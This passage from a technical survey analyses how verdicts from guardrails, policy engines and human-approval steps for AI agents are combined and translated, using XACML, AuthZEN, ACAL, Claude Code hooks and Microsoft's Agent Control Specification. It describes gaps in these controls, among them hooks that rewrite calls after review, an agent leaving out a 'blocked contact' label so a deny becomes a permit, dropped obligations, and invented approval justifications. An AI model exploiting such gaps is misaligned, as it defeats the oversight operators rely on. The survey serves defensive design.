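| Policy engine, then redactor | Deny, because the file contains a home address | Deny |
| Redactor, then policy engine | Allow, and the cleaned file goes out | Allow, because the blocked address now reads `{EMAIL}` |

If the policy engine runs first, it issues a deny because of a home address that the redactor would have removed, so the new accountant gets nothing. If the redactor runs first, the redacted file goes to the former accountant. That file may still contain account balances, and the customer had asked the company not to write to this person. In both cases, the policy engine applied its rules correctly to the version it received.

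Neither order works for both recipients, so either the gateway has to check the recipient against the original file and the content against the redacted one, or the company has to keep the block list where the redactor can't change it.

Rewriting can also widen a permission. If the policy engine allows an email to `audit-team` and the mail tool then replaces that alias with its members, one of them may be outside the company. To catch this, the gateway could store a fingerprint (a short code computed from the content) with each verdict and refuse to send an email whose fingerprint doesn't match. It could also repeat the checks after every change, but the checks might never end if one tool keeps adding a footer with a contact address and another keeps removing it.

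Hook systems often don't guarantee the order in which hooks run. Anthropic runs the hooks for a tool call in parallel and advises developers to write each one to act independently. OpenAI's Codex also launches matching hooks at the same time. In either system, a recipient check may therefore run before a redactor has finished.

In auto mode, Claude Code can deny a call that a hook rewrote after the classifier reviewed it. The model can then propose the rewritten call itself, so that the classifier reviews it. The hook runs again and may still deny the call or ask the user, but if the model repeated the rewritten input exactly, Claude Code drops any further rewriting, so the version that runs is the one the classifier reviewed. This safeguard is partial because, in some sessions, certain hooks can still change shell commands and file edits without this denial.

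### What has to travel with a request for approval

The verdict "ask" doesn't specify whom the gateway should ask or what it should do if nobody replies. For the email, a complete request might specify that the customer's account manager can approve this version of the file for this recipient until 5 p.m., that the gateway cancels the email if there is no answer, and that the policy engine checks the email again after approval. AuthZEN has a separate profile for approvals.

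**Who may approve.** Tallam's escalate primitive specifies which authority must decide. Claude Code can send a request to a connected program and to hooks at the same time, and it uses the first decision it receives. A script may therefore approve the email before a person has read the request.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) shows the log of an example email agent. The agent's approval settings specify the channel, the kind of response, when to ask ("after email is generated") and who approves (the "initiator"), but no deadline. If the initiator is the employee who requested the email, they can catch the agent's mistakes but may miss their own.

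**What the approval covers.** OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, pauses a run when calls need approval and returns a list of them. According to OpenAI's *Human in the loop*, the developer's program can approve a single call or approve the same tool for the rest of the run. If a manager chooses the second option for the email to the accountant, the agent can also email anyone else without further approval until the run ends. A Chinese edition of the guide, *人机协作*, adds that when an agent uses another agent as a tool, both the call to the helper and the tools inside it may need approval. A manager who approves the call to the helper may therefore still need to approve the emails it proposes.

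Approvals in Claude Code can last longer than a run. A hook that approves a request can also add a permission rule, either for the current session or in a settings file, where it stays until someone removes it.

Designs differ in how long an agent waits for a person to answer. Tallam sets a time limit for pause and defer but not for escalate, so an agent that escalates waits until the authority responds. Claude Code sets no time limit on a deferred call either, though a cleanup deletes the session from disk, by default after 30 days. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* compares approval methods with typical waits from minutes to years. In one of them, the developer sets an expiry time. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* describes time limits that survive disruptions such as a server crash.

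If nobody answers, it is sensible to cancel the email. But when an agent tries to halt a faulty payment run, the halt may need to go ahead without an answer, since every hour of delay costs money. The gateway can't determine which default to use from the word "ask" alone.

**Whether approval overrides a deny.** An approval can replace the earlier verdict, or it can count as a new fact in a second evaluation. If it replaces the verdict, a manager can approve an email containing a file that the company's rules prohibit sending. In a second evaluation, the approval satisfies a rule that requires one, but a prohibition still blocks the email. The second evaluation also catches changes made while waiting for approval, such as the customer blocking the accountant. But the policy engine has to receive the approval as input, or it will return "ask" again.

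Claude Code largely follows the second approach. Deny rules still apply after a hook approves a request, and Claude Code checks the call again if the hook has edited it. When a program resumes a deferred call, the hook that deferred it runs again and returns a new decision. Agent Policy's draft standard, *Policy Decision*, allows overrides but requires the receiver to record each one as a separate waiver and leave the original decision unchanged.

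An approver's edits can cause problems even when they pass every rule. LangChain, which makes a library for building agents, warns that large changes to a tool's arguments may lead the model to reconsider its plan and run the tool more than once. If a manager removes an attachment from an email before approving it, the agent might send a second email to deliver the attachment.

People also become less reliable approvers the more often a system asks them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. If a company escalates every uncertain file to a person, that person may approve nearly all of them without reading them.

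### Warnings and denials that stop nothing

A warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. In Claude Code, a hook's warning message goes to the user, not the model. In applications built on Anthropic's Agent SDK, the message may not appear at all, depending on the event. Anthropic recommends a separate log for developers who need to see every decision. An unattended agent may have no user to warn, and a warning that arrives after an email has been sent serves only as a record.

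Warnings can also look like failures. Some hook authors end a script with exit code 1 to signal a warning, but a script that crashes can return the same code. Under Claude Code's usual settings, the tool call continues in both cases. The user can't tell from the code whether the check found a minor problem or never finished.

Like Bedrock's detect mode, audit-only mode lets a company try out a rule before enforcing it. The log records "deny", but the gateway lets the action run. Agno, a framework for building agents, offers a similar choice for approvals. A workflow can either pause for an administrator's decision or log the event and continue. A check can also become audit-only by accident, for example when a developer sets a Claude Code hook to run asynchronously.

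Anyone who counts denials can misread such a log. If a new rule runs in audit-only mode for a week and the log shows 40 denials, a manager might report that the company stopped 40 risky emails, even though it sent all of them.

The count can mislead again when enforcement begins. If the agents retry as often as those in the LeanGuard tests did when given no reasons for a denial, about 1.6 attempts per action, the same 40 emails would produce about 64 denials in the first week. The agents would seem to be breaking the rule more often, although they were only retrying the same emails. To avoid both mistakes, a log needs one field for the verdict and another for whether the action ran.

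### Obligations that the receiver may not ignore

An obligation makes a verdict conditional. If the policy engine returns "allow" for an email with the obligation to encrypt its attachment, and the gateway has no encryption software, the gateway has to refuse the email, because the verdict doesn't allow sending the attachment unencrypted.

Some instructions are optional. The policy engine might advise the gateway to tell the user that the recipient is new, but a gateway that can't do this can still send the email. XACML calls binding instructions obligations and optional ones advice. Agent Policy requires receivers to fulfil obligations before they execute, export, display or store anything, and forbids them from treating advice as an enforceable control.

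An adapter that puts obligations and advice into one list of notes loses the difference between them. A receiver that treats every note as advice may send files without the required encryption, while one that treats every note as an obligation will block emails when it can't display a message. Sending unencrypted files is the more dangerous mistake, and it is harder to notice because the email arrives normally.

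In an example from Agent Policy, the verdict on a shell command is "ask", with an obligation to run the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the command can affect. The user's approval satisfies the "ask" but not the obligation, so an enforcement point without a sandbox must still refuse the command. Tallam applies a similar rule across the whole architecture, requiring every layer involved to confirm that it has carried out its part of the decision before an action proceeds.

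"Fulfil or refuse" works best for duties that the gateway can complete before the action, such as encryption. If the duty is to delete the sent copy after 30 days, the gateway has to send the email first and can only schedule the deletion. If the deletion later fails, it is too late to refuse the email, so the policy's author has to decide whether a scheduled deletion is enough to let the email go out.

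## Combining and translating verdicts from several tools

Even when every check finishes, the verdicts may disagree. In the email example, the guardrail might deny the email because the attached file contains a home address, while the policy engine permits it because the recipient is an approved accountant. To decide whether to send the email, the gateway needs a combining rule, a procedure that turns several verdicts into one.

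### The main combining rules

XACML has the most fully specified combining rules. The table shows what they return when the two tools disagree and when no policy covers the email.

| Combining rule | How it works | Guardrail denies, policy engine permits | No policy covers the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Any deny wins | Deny | NotApplicable |
| Permit-overrides | Any permit wins | Permit | NotApplicable |
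| First-applicable | The first verdict that isn't an abstention wins | Depends on the order | NotApplicable |
| Deny-unless-permit | Any permit wins; everything else becomes a deny | Permit | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Any deny wins; everything else becomes a permit | Deny | Permit |
| Only-one-applicable | Uses the one policy that applies; two or more count as an error | Indeterminate | NotApplicable |

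Under deny-unless-permit, a single permit outweighs any number of denials, so the rule is less strict than its name suggests. A company using it would send the file with the home address. OASIS intends it for cases where permits should have priority and the result must always be either permit or deny.

The first-applicable rule is common in firewalls. In XACML's version, an error ends the evaluation with Indeterminate, even if a later policy would have given a clear answer. Microsoft's draft procedure for backend errors instead skips the failed backend and uses the next answer. The two procedures give the same results when there are no errors.

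Several recent designs for agents rank their verdicts and apply the strictest one. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a guardrail system for groups of agents, ranks them from strictest to least strict as block, confirmation, reflection, and allow. Confirmation pauses the action until the user approves it, and reflection lets it continue but gives the agent feedback. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) ranks Deny above Approve and Approve above Allow. "Approve" here means that the action still needs approval, so an adapter that read it as "approved" would let an action such as sending an email go ahead too early.

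Neither ranking has a level for a check that ends in an error, so an adapter has to turn the error into one of the listed verdicts, or leave it out, before the combining rule runs.

Some systems don't use a fixed ranking. Joshi and colleagues' engine lets a higher authority decide that a particular permission outranks a particular prohibition. They point out that a company can't do this in Cedar, where the rule that a forbid beats a permit is built in. Accounts of Open Policy Agent (OPA) differ. Joshi and colleagues say that how it resolves conflicts depends on the order in which it loads policy bundles, while *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) describes explicit deny-overrides or permit-overrides rules. An integrator would have to check the policies and configuration of each installation.

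*From Alignment to Access Control* also covers systems that resolve disagreements by letting agents vote, asking a language model to decide, or picking the policy whose text is most similar to the request. Similarity matching can make the result vary when it should be fixed. None of these methods, including the fixed rankings, has formal guarantees when a soft content policy conflicts with a hard access rule, as happens here between the guardrail and the policy engine.

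### Deny-overrides when a check fails

A failed check matters only if its missing answer could have changed the result. XACML 3.0 therefore distinguishes Indeterminate{D} (a possible deny), Indeterminate{P} (a possible permit), and Indeterminate{DP} (either). For deny-overrides, the engine uses the first line in this list that fits.

| Line | If the verdicts include | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
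| 1 | Deny | Deny | No other answer could change it |
| 2 | Indeterminate{DP} | Indeterminate{DP} | The failed check could have gone either way |
| 3 | Indeterminate{D}, with a Permit or an Indeterminate{P} | Indeterminate{DP} | One policy might have denied, and another permits or might have |
| 4 | Indeterminate{D} | Indeterminate{D} | A policy might have denied, and none could have permitted |
| 5 | Permit | Permit | Any remaining failure could only have been another permit |
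| 6 | Indeterminate{P} | Indeterminate{P} | A policy might have permitted, and none could have denied |
| 7 | Only NotApplicable | NotApplicable | No policy takes a position |

The extended values are useful because of lines 3 and 5. Suppose one policy permits the email and another fails to evaluate. If the failed policy contains only a prohibition, the result is Indeterminate{DP}, because the prohibition might have applied. If it contains only a permission, the email can go out, because a second permit would not have changed the result.

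The older version of deny-overrides treats any failure as a deny when it combines policies. Given a Permit and an Indeterminate{P}, it returns Deny, while the 3.0 version returns Permit. OASIS recommends the newer version but keeps both in the standard under different identifiers, so two engines can each run "deny-overrides" and give opposite answers to the same request.

In *Some Doubts On Indeterminate Result With 3.0*, Asela Pathberiya (2012) asked the XACML mailing lists whether to send the extended Indeterminate values to the enforcement point, since the message format had no place for them. The standard requires a plain Indeterminate instead.

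This affects a company that spreads its policies over several engines. Suppose one policy fails with Indeterminate{P} and another permits the email. If both policies are in one engine, line 5 gives Permit. If they are in separate engines, the gateway receives a Permit and a plain Indeterminate, which doesn't show that the failed policy could not have returned Deny. The cautious choice is to treat the plain value as Indeterminate{DP}, as OASIS requires inside an engine when the details are missing. The result is then Indeterminate, and a deny-biased gateway blocks an email that a single engine would have allowed under the same policies.

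Combining verdicts can also lose obligations. Under permit-overrides, an engine may evaluate policies in any order and stop at the first permit. Suppose one policy permits the email on condition that the gateway encrypts the attachment, and another permits it unconditionally. If the engine evaluates the unconditional policy first, the gateway may never receive the encryption duty. OASIS acknowledges that the obligations can vary and offers versions of the rules with a fixed order. AgentBound, a framework described in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), collects all obligations and lets an action run only when every one has been met. It also prevents a later approval from overriding a missing authorization.

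### Why translating first can change the result

Many gateways accept only true or false, so an adapter has to translate richer verdicts into that form. The result can depend on whether the adapter translates the verdicts before or after they are combined.

Suppose the company consults two engines about the email. The payments engine returns NotApplicable because its rules don't cover email, and the email engine returns Permit. Combining these verdicts under deny-overrides gives Permit, which the adapter translates to `true`, and the email goes out. If the adapter instead translates each verdict before they are combined, turning Permit into `true` and anything else into `false`, the gateway receives `false` and `true`. A gateway that requires every answer to be `true` then blocks the email.

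The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose one engine enforces the company's only rule against emailing blocked contacts, and the lookup it needs fails. A second engine permits the email.

| Verdicts | Combined under XACML's deny-overrides | What the adapter does first | Result after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotApplicable, Permit | Permit | Turns NotApplicable into `false` | Deny |
| Indeterminate{D}, Permit | Indeterminate | Skips the failed check | Permit |

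In the second row, the adapter has changed "this may be prohibited" to "no objection". Cedar does the same within a single engine when a rule fails, but it at least returns a list of errors.

A more sophisticated combining rule can't recover the distinction lost in translation. Suppose the email engine permits an email, and the payments engine returns either Deny or NotApplicable. Deny-overrides should block the email on Deny and send it on NotApplicable. But translation turns both of those verdicts into `false`, so in either case the gateway receives `true` from the email engine and `false` from the payments engine. Any rule that uses only those two values must return the same answer in both cases, so one of the answers is wrong.

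The same argument applies to any translation from four values to two, because at least two of the original values must share a label. If *f* is the translation and *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*), then *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*y*)) for every later step *g*, so no later step can distinguish *x* from *y* using the label alone. The message has to include the missing information in another field, as ERC-8354 does by sending the kind of refusal alongside the decision.

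Some translations are harmless, though, and there is a simple test for them. Crampton and Morisset (2011), in *PTaCL*, a language for access-control policies, describe common combining rules as taking the lowest or highest verdict in a particular order. A translation that never reverses that order gives the same result before or after combining. For an adapter that turns abstentions into denials, and leaving errors aside, the test gives these results:

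| Combining rule | Order of verdicts | Verdict chosen | Safe to turn NotApplicable into Deny first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny < Permit < NotApplicable | Lowest | No |
| Permit-overrides | NotApplicable < Deny < Permit | Highest | Yes |
| Strict conjunction | Deny < NotApplicable < Permit | Lowest | Yes |

Under deny-overrides, when the adapter turns NotApplicable into a denial, it moves it from the top of the order to the bottom, where it overrides every permit. Under strict conjunction, the conversion changes nothing because an abstention already prevents a permit. Crampton and Morisset prove this case.

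An adapter for deny-overrides could pass the test by turning NotApplicable into Permit, but then an email that no policy covers would be sent. It is better to combine the full verdicts and translate only the final result. OASIS's advice to use deny-unless-permit at the top of a policy structure has this effect, because the policies below it can use deny-overrides with all the original values, and only their combined result becomes a yes or no.

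### How many adapters a common form saves

Suppose *M* checking tools each return verdicts in their own format, and *N* hosts, such as gateways and agent frameworks, each expect a different one. Connecting every tool to every host takes *M* × *N* adapters. With a common format, each tool needs one adapter into it and each host needs one out of it, for a total of *M* + *N*. For six tools and five hosts, that is 11 adapters instead of 30.

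With a common form, a developer also has to update only one adapter instead of five when one of the six tools revises its reply format. Having fewer adapters reduces inconsistency too. Thirty adapters written by different teams may handle a timeout in several ways, even when they connect the same tool to different hosts.

For *M* tools and *N* hosts, a common form saves (*M* − 1)(*N* − 1) − 1 adapters. With two tools and two hosts, it saves none. A company with three tools and a single gateway needs three direct adapters, but four if it introduces a common form on its own. Most of the savings therefore go to vendors whose products have to work with many others, unless the vendors adopt the common form themselves and the company no longer has to write adapters.

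The count also doesn't measure translation quality. With a common form, every verdict is translated twice instead of once. If the form has no value for an abstention, no host can tell abstentions from other verdicts, even one that supports abstentions. A direct adapter between two products that both support abstentions would keep that distinction.

### Formal models of combining

*The Logic of XACML* (Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, 2011) turns the rules for XACML 3.0 into arithmetic. It represents each verdict as a pair of numbers, one for deny and one for permit. A 1 means that the effect applies, ½ means that it might have applied if the evaluation had not failed, and 0 means that it doesn't apply.

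- Deny is [1, 0] and Permit is [0, 1].
- NotApplicable is [0, 0].
- Indeterminate{D} is [½, 0], Indeterminate{P} is [0, ½] and Indeterminate{DP} is [½, ½].

Deny-overrides takes the largest deny number and the largest permit number among the verdicts. If the deny number is 1, the result is Deny. If the deny number is ½ and the permit number is at least ½, the result is Indeterminate{DP}. Otherwise, the result is the pair of these two numbers.

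When the check for the prohibition on blocked contacts fails, the verdicts are [½, 0] and [0, 1]. Taking the larger number in each position gives [½, 1], which is Indeterminate{DP}. An adapter that skips the failed check replaces [½, 0] with [0, 0], which removes the only sign of a possible prohibition, and the result becomes [0, 1], a Permit.

The notation makes it easy to define new rules. Ramli and colleagues give the example of "all permit", which permits an action only if every policy does. A company might want this rule for payments above a certain amount, but it would have to leave out any engine that abstains on payments.

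Other researchers have used the philosopher Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic, whose values are true, false, neither and both. In access control, "neither" means that no policy applies, and "both" means that one policy permits the action while another denies it. Crampton and Williams (2017) explain in *Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* that the logic orders these values in two ways. One order runs from false to true, with "neither" and "both" in between. The other runs from "neither" (no information) to "both" (too much), with true and false in between. Combining a permit and a deny in the second order gives "both", so the result still shows that the policies conflict.

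With such a value, the gateway could send the disputed email to an employee with a note that the guardrail and the policy engine returned conflicting verdicts. XACML's deny-overrides returns an ordinary Deny instead. Ramli and colleagues observe that a conflict may indicate badly designed policies, and they sketch a version of their model that keeps the conflict as [1, 1]. But a conflict between two tools that examine different things may be normal.

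Confusing a conflict with an error leads to wrong results. Ramli and colleagues examine an earlier Belnap model of XACML that treats Indeterminate as "both". For a Permit and an Indeterminate under permit-overrides, that model returns a deny, but the standard returns Permit. They also combine an Indeterminate{P} with a Deny under permit-overrides. The Belnap model returns a deny, another model called D-algebra returns a conflict, and XACML 3.0 returns Indeterminate{DP}. Specialists modelling the same standard can reach three answers, so an adapter developer is unlikely to do better by guessing from the verdicts' names.

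According to Crampton and Williams, XACML's standard combining rules also can't produce some decision tables. A policy author then has to accept an approximation or write a custom rule, and adding one custom rule doesn't guarantee that the next table will be possible. They construct a four-valued language in which an author can derive a policy mechanically from any decision table. For a gateway with two or three tools, writing out the table may be the most useful part, because whoever writes it has to decide what happens in every combination.

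### Withholding a fact to get a better verdict

In OASIS's credit-risk example, the person hid a whole record, but Crampton and Morisset show that under deny-overrides, leaving out part of a record can also turn a denial into a permit. In their example, company A lets its workers read a confidential file unless they also work for a competitor, B. Someone who works for both is refused if they list both employers but permitted if they list only A, because the prohibition then no longer applies.

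The email example has the same weakness if the agent supplies the facts about the recipient. Suppose the former accountant has two labels, "accountant" and "blocked contact", and the company's policy permits emails except to blocked contacts. If the agent sends only the label "accountant", the engine returns Permit. The agent may not intend to deceive anyone and may have just copied the first label it found. Marking the label as mandatory doesn't help, because the request does contain a label.

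One of the two defences Crampton and Morisset propose is to get the facts from a source that returns either all the labels or none. The engine can then detect when the labels are missing, and it works out every decision the policy could have reached with and without the missing facts. It allows the action only if all of those decisions are permits. If the policy doesn't treat any facts as optional, removing facts can only add possible decisions, so a request that succeeds with fewer facts would also have succeeded with all of them. Crampton and Morisset checked the proof with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

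The other defence is strict conjunction, which doesn't depend on the source. A rule that doesn't match prevents a permit instead of being ignored. The company would have to replace "not a blocked contact" with a requirement that the recipient have a label such as "approved contact". Leaving out that label can only hurt the requester. But the company could no longer use XACML's usual combining rules, and an engine that abstains on email would again block every email.

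For a company with an ordinary gateway, the simplest version of the first defence is to have the gateway look up the recipient in the customer directory and ignore any labels from the agent. This works only if the directory returns a complete record or reports that it can't.

### A test of deny precedence

Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, measured how much a combining rule matters for agents. Their system checks each proposed action against a set of rules and the supporting documents, such as an approved change ticket. It then decides in this order:

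1. Deny, if any matching rule denies the action.
2. Review by a person, if a matching rule requires it, a required document is missing or unacceptable, or no rule matches.
3. Allow, in all other cases.

Because a deny comes first, adding a permissive rule or changing the order of the rules can never turn a denial into an allow.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested the system on 60,000 artificial cases, in 30 separately generated sets of 2,000. The cases covered public administration, health care, finance, software engineering and office work, and included forged signatures, outdated documents and conflicting rules. The full system chose the correct verdict in 98.9% of cases and never allowed an action that should have gone to review or been denied.

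They then removed one control at a time. Without deny precedence, the system wrongly allowed 21.15% of all cases, or about 423 in each set of 2,000, and its accuracy fell to 76.8%. Without the document check, it wrongly allowed 28.73%, the only higher rate. Without the rule that sends unknown actions to review, it wrongly allowed 12.84%.

Removing deny precedence caused some ordinary requests to be wrongly allowed, but no simulated attacks. This suggests that a company can't rely on attack testing alone to find a bad rule for combining verdicts.

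The 21% depends on how many conflicting rules the test generator produced, so it is not an estimate for real companies. The correct answers also followed the same logic that the system was built to enforce. A simple role-based check wrongly allowed 50.5% of the cases, partly because it could not represent missing documents or human review.

A second test used 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people labelled them independently and agreed on every one, allowing 80 of the actions. VeriWeave Govern allowed 50 of those 80 and sent the other 30 to review, for an overall accuracy of 80%. OPA and Cedar, running equivalent policies, had the same accuracy and made the same kind of error, so the policies probably caused the errors. The language model Gemma 4 31B matched the labels in 97.3% of cases. None of the four systems allowed anything that the labellers would have stopped. The removal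 experiments used only the artificial cases, so the human labels don't show how much deny precedence contributed.

VeriWeave's procedure also assumes that one system holds all the rules. If the payments engine and the email engine each ran it separately, the payments engine would find no rule matching an email and return "review". A gateway that used the strictest verdict would then send every email to a person, even if the email engine returned "allow". If one system held the same rules, the allowed emails would go out without review.

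### The customer's file under three combining rules

In the original email example, the guardrail finds no personal data in the customer's file and the policy engine times out. If the engine's policies include both permissions and prohibitions, its missing verdict counts as Indeterminate{DP}. An adapter must also translate the guardrail's clean scan. It could record the scan as Permit, or it could record it as NotApplicable on the grounds that the scan doesn't check whether this recipient may have the file.

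| Combining rule | Clean scan recorded as Permit | Clean scan recorded as NotApplicable |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Indeterminate |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Deny |

If the adapter records a Permit, two of the three rules allow the file to be sent even though nothing has checked the recipient. If it records NotApplicable, none of the rules allows this, although deny-unless-permit returns Deny when no policy has denied the request.

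Deny-overrides with NotApplicable gives the most useful result. It shows that the question is still open, so the gateway can query the policy engine again. If the engine then returns Permit or Deny, that becomes the combined verdict. If the guardrail had found a home address and returned Deny, deny-overrides would block the email even if the engine permitted it, whereas the other two rules would let it through.

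The weakness of this choice is that a clean scan recorded as NotApplicable has the same effect on the result as no scan at all. If the gateway never calls the guardrail, a permit from the policy engine is enough to send the file. The company therefore needs a separate list of required checks, and the gateway has to confirm that each one has finished before combining their verdicts.

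## Specifications that define a shared verdict

The company in the email example needs adapters because every product it bought has its own verdict format. If the vendors all followed one specification, most of the work of building adapters would be unnecessary. Several organisations published candidate specifications in 2026. All of them require the receiver to stop a denied action, but they differ on the information it receives when a check fails, when no rule applies or when a person could still approve the action.

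### A required yes or no

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, approved the AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0 as a final specification in January 2026. The specification's contributors include employees of AWS, Cerbos and VNG Realisatie, which works for Dutch municipalities. The Dutch government has its own profile of the interface. The verdict is a single true-or-false `decision`, and each implementer defines the meaning of the optional `context` field.

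Gazitt and colleagues define the two values only for successful evaluations, so an error has no value of its own. How an error is reported depends on whether the gateway sends one question or several. If the gateway sends a question about one email while the policy engine's database is down, the engine will probably return HTTP status 500 (internal error). If the gateway sends three questions together and the database fails during one of them, the engine returns status 200 (success) and marks the failed item `false`. Adding an error entry to the context is optional, so the failure can look like a refusal.

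A gateway that sends several requests together can set how the engine handles them. By default, the engine evaluates them all. Under `deny_on_first_deny`, it stops at the first denial and treats an error as a denial. If the gateway sends a recipient check followed by an attachment check, and the recipient lookup fails, the engine returns one `false` and never evaluates the attachment. In a sample reply for this setting, three requests produce two answers. The second gives `deny_on_first_deny` as its reason, which explains why the engine stopped but not why it denied the request. The third setting, `permit_on_first_permit`, stops at the first approval, so it suits alternatives, such as three roles that would each allow access. If a gateway used it for checks that all have to pass, it would send the email after the first `true`.

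The interface has no way to abstain, so the payments engine has to return `true` or `false` for an email that its rules don't cover. The engine could include an explanation in the context, but another vendor's gateway may not be able to interpret it.

A gateway can also ignore duties attached to a `true` verdict. Suppose the engine permits the email but uses the context to require that the attachment be encrypted. A gateway that doesn't understand this requirement "MAY choose to reject the decision", so it may also send the file unencrypted. Another rule, intended to keep old software working with new messages, requires receivers to ignore unknown fields. If a developer applied that rule inside the context, the gateway would discard the encryption duty every time.

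Later versions may add to the interface but not modify it, so `decision` will probably remain a true-or-false value, and any new kind of verdict will have to go in the context. The advantage is that if a new kind of refusal has the value `false`, an old gateway will block the action even though it can't read the details.

A decision point can also publish a description of itself at a fixed web address, including a list of its optional capabilities. The specification includes a request for IANA, which keeps the internet's registries of names and numbers, to maintain a public list of capability names. A gateway could use the description to check that an engine supports approvals before anyone relies on that support. A working group could use the same mechanism for a fixed set of error codes.

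Without such an addition, conformance tests can check that an engine supports the required HTTPS interface and returns a denial as `false` with status 200, but not whether an entry in the context has the same meaning across engines.

### Asking for approval after a refusal

A draft profile fills in one part of the context. McGuinness (2026), in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, proposes a standard way for a gateway to request approval after a denial. Draft 1 is dated June 2026. For an email that needs a manager's consent, the exchange has five steps:

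1. The policy engine returns `false` and puts an `access_request` object in the context.
2. The gateway submits a request to the approval service.
3. The service returns a task handle, which identifies the request and gives an address for checking its status.
4. The gateway checks that address from time to time or waits for a message from the service.
5. After the manager approves, the gateway asks the policy engine again and sends the email only if the new answer is `true`.

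The `access_request` object marks denials that a person could resolve. The engine may include it only if the denial is eligible for a request. If the object is missing, the gateway must treat the denial as one it can't appeal, whatever else the context contains. An agent therefore knows whether asking is worthwhile, but when the object is missing, it can't tell a prohibition from a failed check or a used-up quota.

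McGuinness limits the profile to missing authority. If the engine refuses because the gateway left out the recipient's country, a manager's approval is the wrong remedy, since the gateway could supply the missing country. McGuinness leaves that case to partial evaluation, in which the engine returns the conditions the caller still has to meet.

Each requestable denial has an expiry time, which in McGuinness's example is ten minutes after the evaluation. It also needs a signed token or an evaluation identifier so the approval service can match the request to a real denial. Unless the engine specifies more, this match covers only the subject, the action and the resource. Suppose the company treats the recipient as the resource and puts a fingerprint of the attachment in the request's context. If the engine's developer leaves the fingerprint off the list of facts that must match, a manager's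 approval of one file could also cover a different file for the same recipient. The profile requires the engine to list every context fact that matters to the authorization. It recommends leaving out facts that change with each request, such as the time, because they would no longer match when the gateway repeats the request.

Several features are meant for software that has no user present. The task handle remains valid if the gateway restarts, so another process can resume the task days later. The approval service can publish a machine-readable description of the information it needs, such as a business justification. If the gateway can't get that information, it must not make it up. It can ask someone for it, pass the request to another authorized component or treat the denial as final. The rule against making up information seems particularly useful for agents, since a language model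 could easily write a plausible justification that nobody had given.

The profile does not specify how managers see or answer requests. A company could replace its gateway and keep its approval service, but each approval service would still have its own screens and its own rules about who may approve.

### Four decisions in a canonical form

ACAL 1.0, an OASIS committee draft dated February 18, 2026, keeps the four decisions of earlier XACML versions, as does XACML 4.0, also a draft. Legg and Dangerville describe ACAL as a version of XACML 3.0's model that no longer depends on the XML data format. It defines the decisions and how an engine reaches them, and separate specifications define how to write them in particular formats.

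Abstentions and errors have their own values, but there is none for escalate. A policy author could permit an email and attach an obligation to get a manager's approval first, but this works only if the gateway can carry out that obligation.

AuthZEN gives all its users one message format. Legg and Dangerville consider it unrealistic to expect every enforcement point in a company to send requests in the same format, now or later. They propose a canonical form for requests and decisions, so that policy authors can write each rule once. In their design, a component called the context handler converts between the canonical form and each product's own format.

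The context handler is an adapter, so it still has to convert NotApplicable to true or false for a mail gateway that accepts only those two values. But the engine can combine its policies before that conversion.

ACAL calls both obligations and advice "notices", so a context handler has to preserve the type of each notice. Companies may also define their own combining rules, so two engines can use the same four decisions correctly and still reach different results from the same policies if one has a custom rule.

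### Eight checkpoints and the duties of the host

Microsoft announced its Agent Control Specification on June 2, 2026. It is open source, and the edition in the company's Agent Governance Toolkit is in public preview. AuthZEN and ACAL apply once a gateway has decided to ask a question. Microsoft also specifies when to ask, with eight checkpoints in an agent's run:

- before the session starts and before it closes
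- after the user's input arrives and before the final output leaves
- before and after each call to the model
- before and after each tool call

At each checkpoint, the host (the software running the agent) sends a full description of the situation, called a snapshot. The decision software keeps no memory between calls. Microsoft gives the example of an agent's access to the chat service Slack, which is harmless when the agent posts a meeting summary but dangerous once it has read a confidential document. A policy can catch this only if the host records that the agent read the document and includes that fact in the next snapshot. If the host omits it, the decision software will judge the snapshot correctly but miss the danger created earlier in the session.

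The specification lets the host call classifiers before the policy runs and add their results to the input as annotations. In the email example, the content guardrail would become one of these classifiers. The policy would treat its clean scan as evidence, so nobody would have to decide whether to record the scan as a permit or an abstention. The policy could require both a clean scan and an approved recipient.

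Microsoft promises the same verdict whenever the policy, the snapshot and the results of any outside calls are the same. A classifier that scores the same file differently on two days can still change the verdict.

The edition in the toolkit has five verdicts and gives the host a duty for each:

| Verdict | What the host has to do |
|---|---|
| `allow` | May proceed |
| `warn` | May proceed, but records the warning or shows it to someone |
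| `deny` | Must block the action |
| `escalate` | Must send the action to an approval service, or fail closed if there is none |
| `transform` | Applies the changed content instead of the original |

The duty for `escalate` covers the unattended agent, whose "ask" may otherwise have no defined result.

Errors produce `deny` with a reason that starts with `runtime_error:`, and the host applies no changes to the content. A host that reads only the verdict will act safely but can't tell the agent whether to retry.

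There is no verdict for abstaining, so the policy's author has to choose a default for when no rule applies. In a tutorial, Microsoft sets the default to `allow` and adds a rule that denies email when the recipient's address ends in `@example.net`. If the email tool also accepts a list of recipients and the agent supplies one, the rule's check causes an error because it expects a single address. By default, OPA continues the evaluation after this error. The deny rule doesn't apply, so the verdict is `allow`. The fail-closed rule doesn't help because the evaluation finished normally. The author could prevent this by setting the default to `deny` and writing rules for what the agent may send.

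### Two lists of verdicts with one version number

The verdicts in Microsoft's announcement differ from those in the toolkit. The announcement lists `allow`, `warn`, `deny` and `escalate`, plus redaction effects, which are changes the host makes to content when it enforces a verdict. Microsoft says the toolkit's edition removes effects and adds `transform` as a separate verdict.

The sample configuration in the announcement and the toolkit's documentation both give the specification's version as `0.3.1-beta`, so a host can't tell from the version number which list of verdicts to expect.

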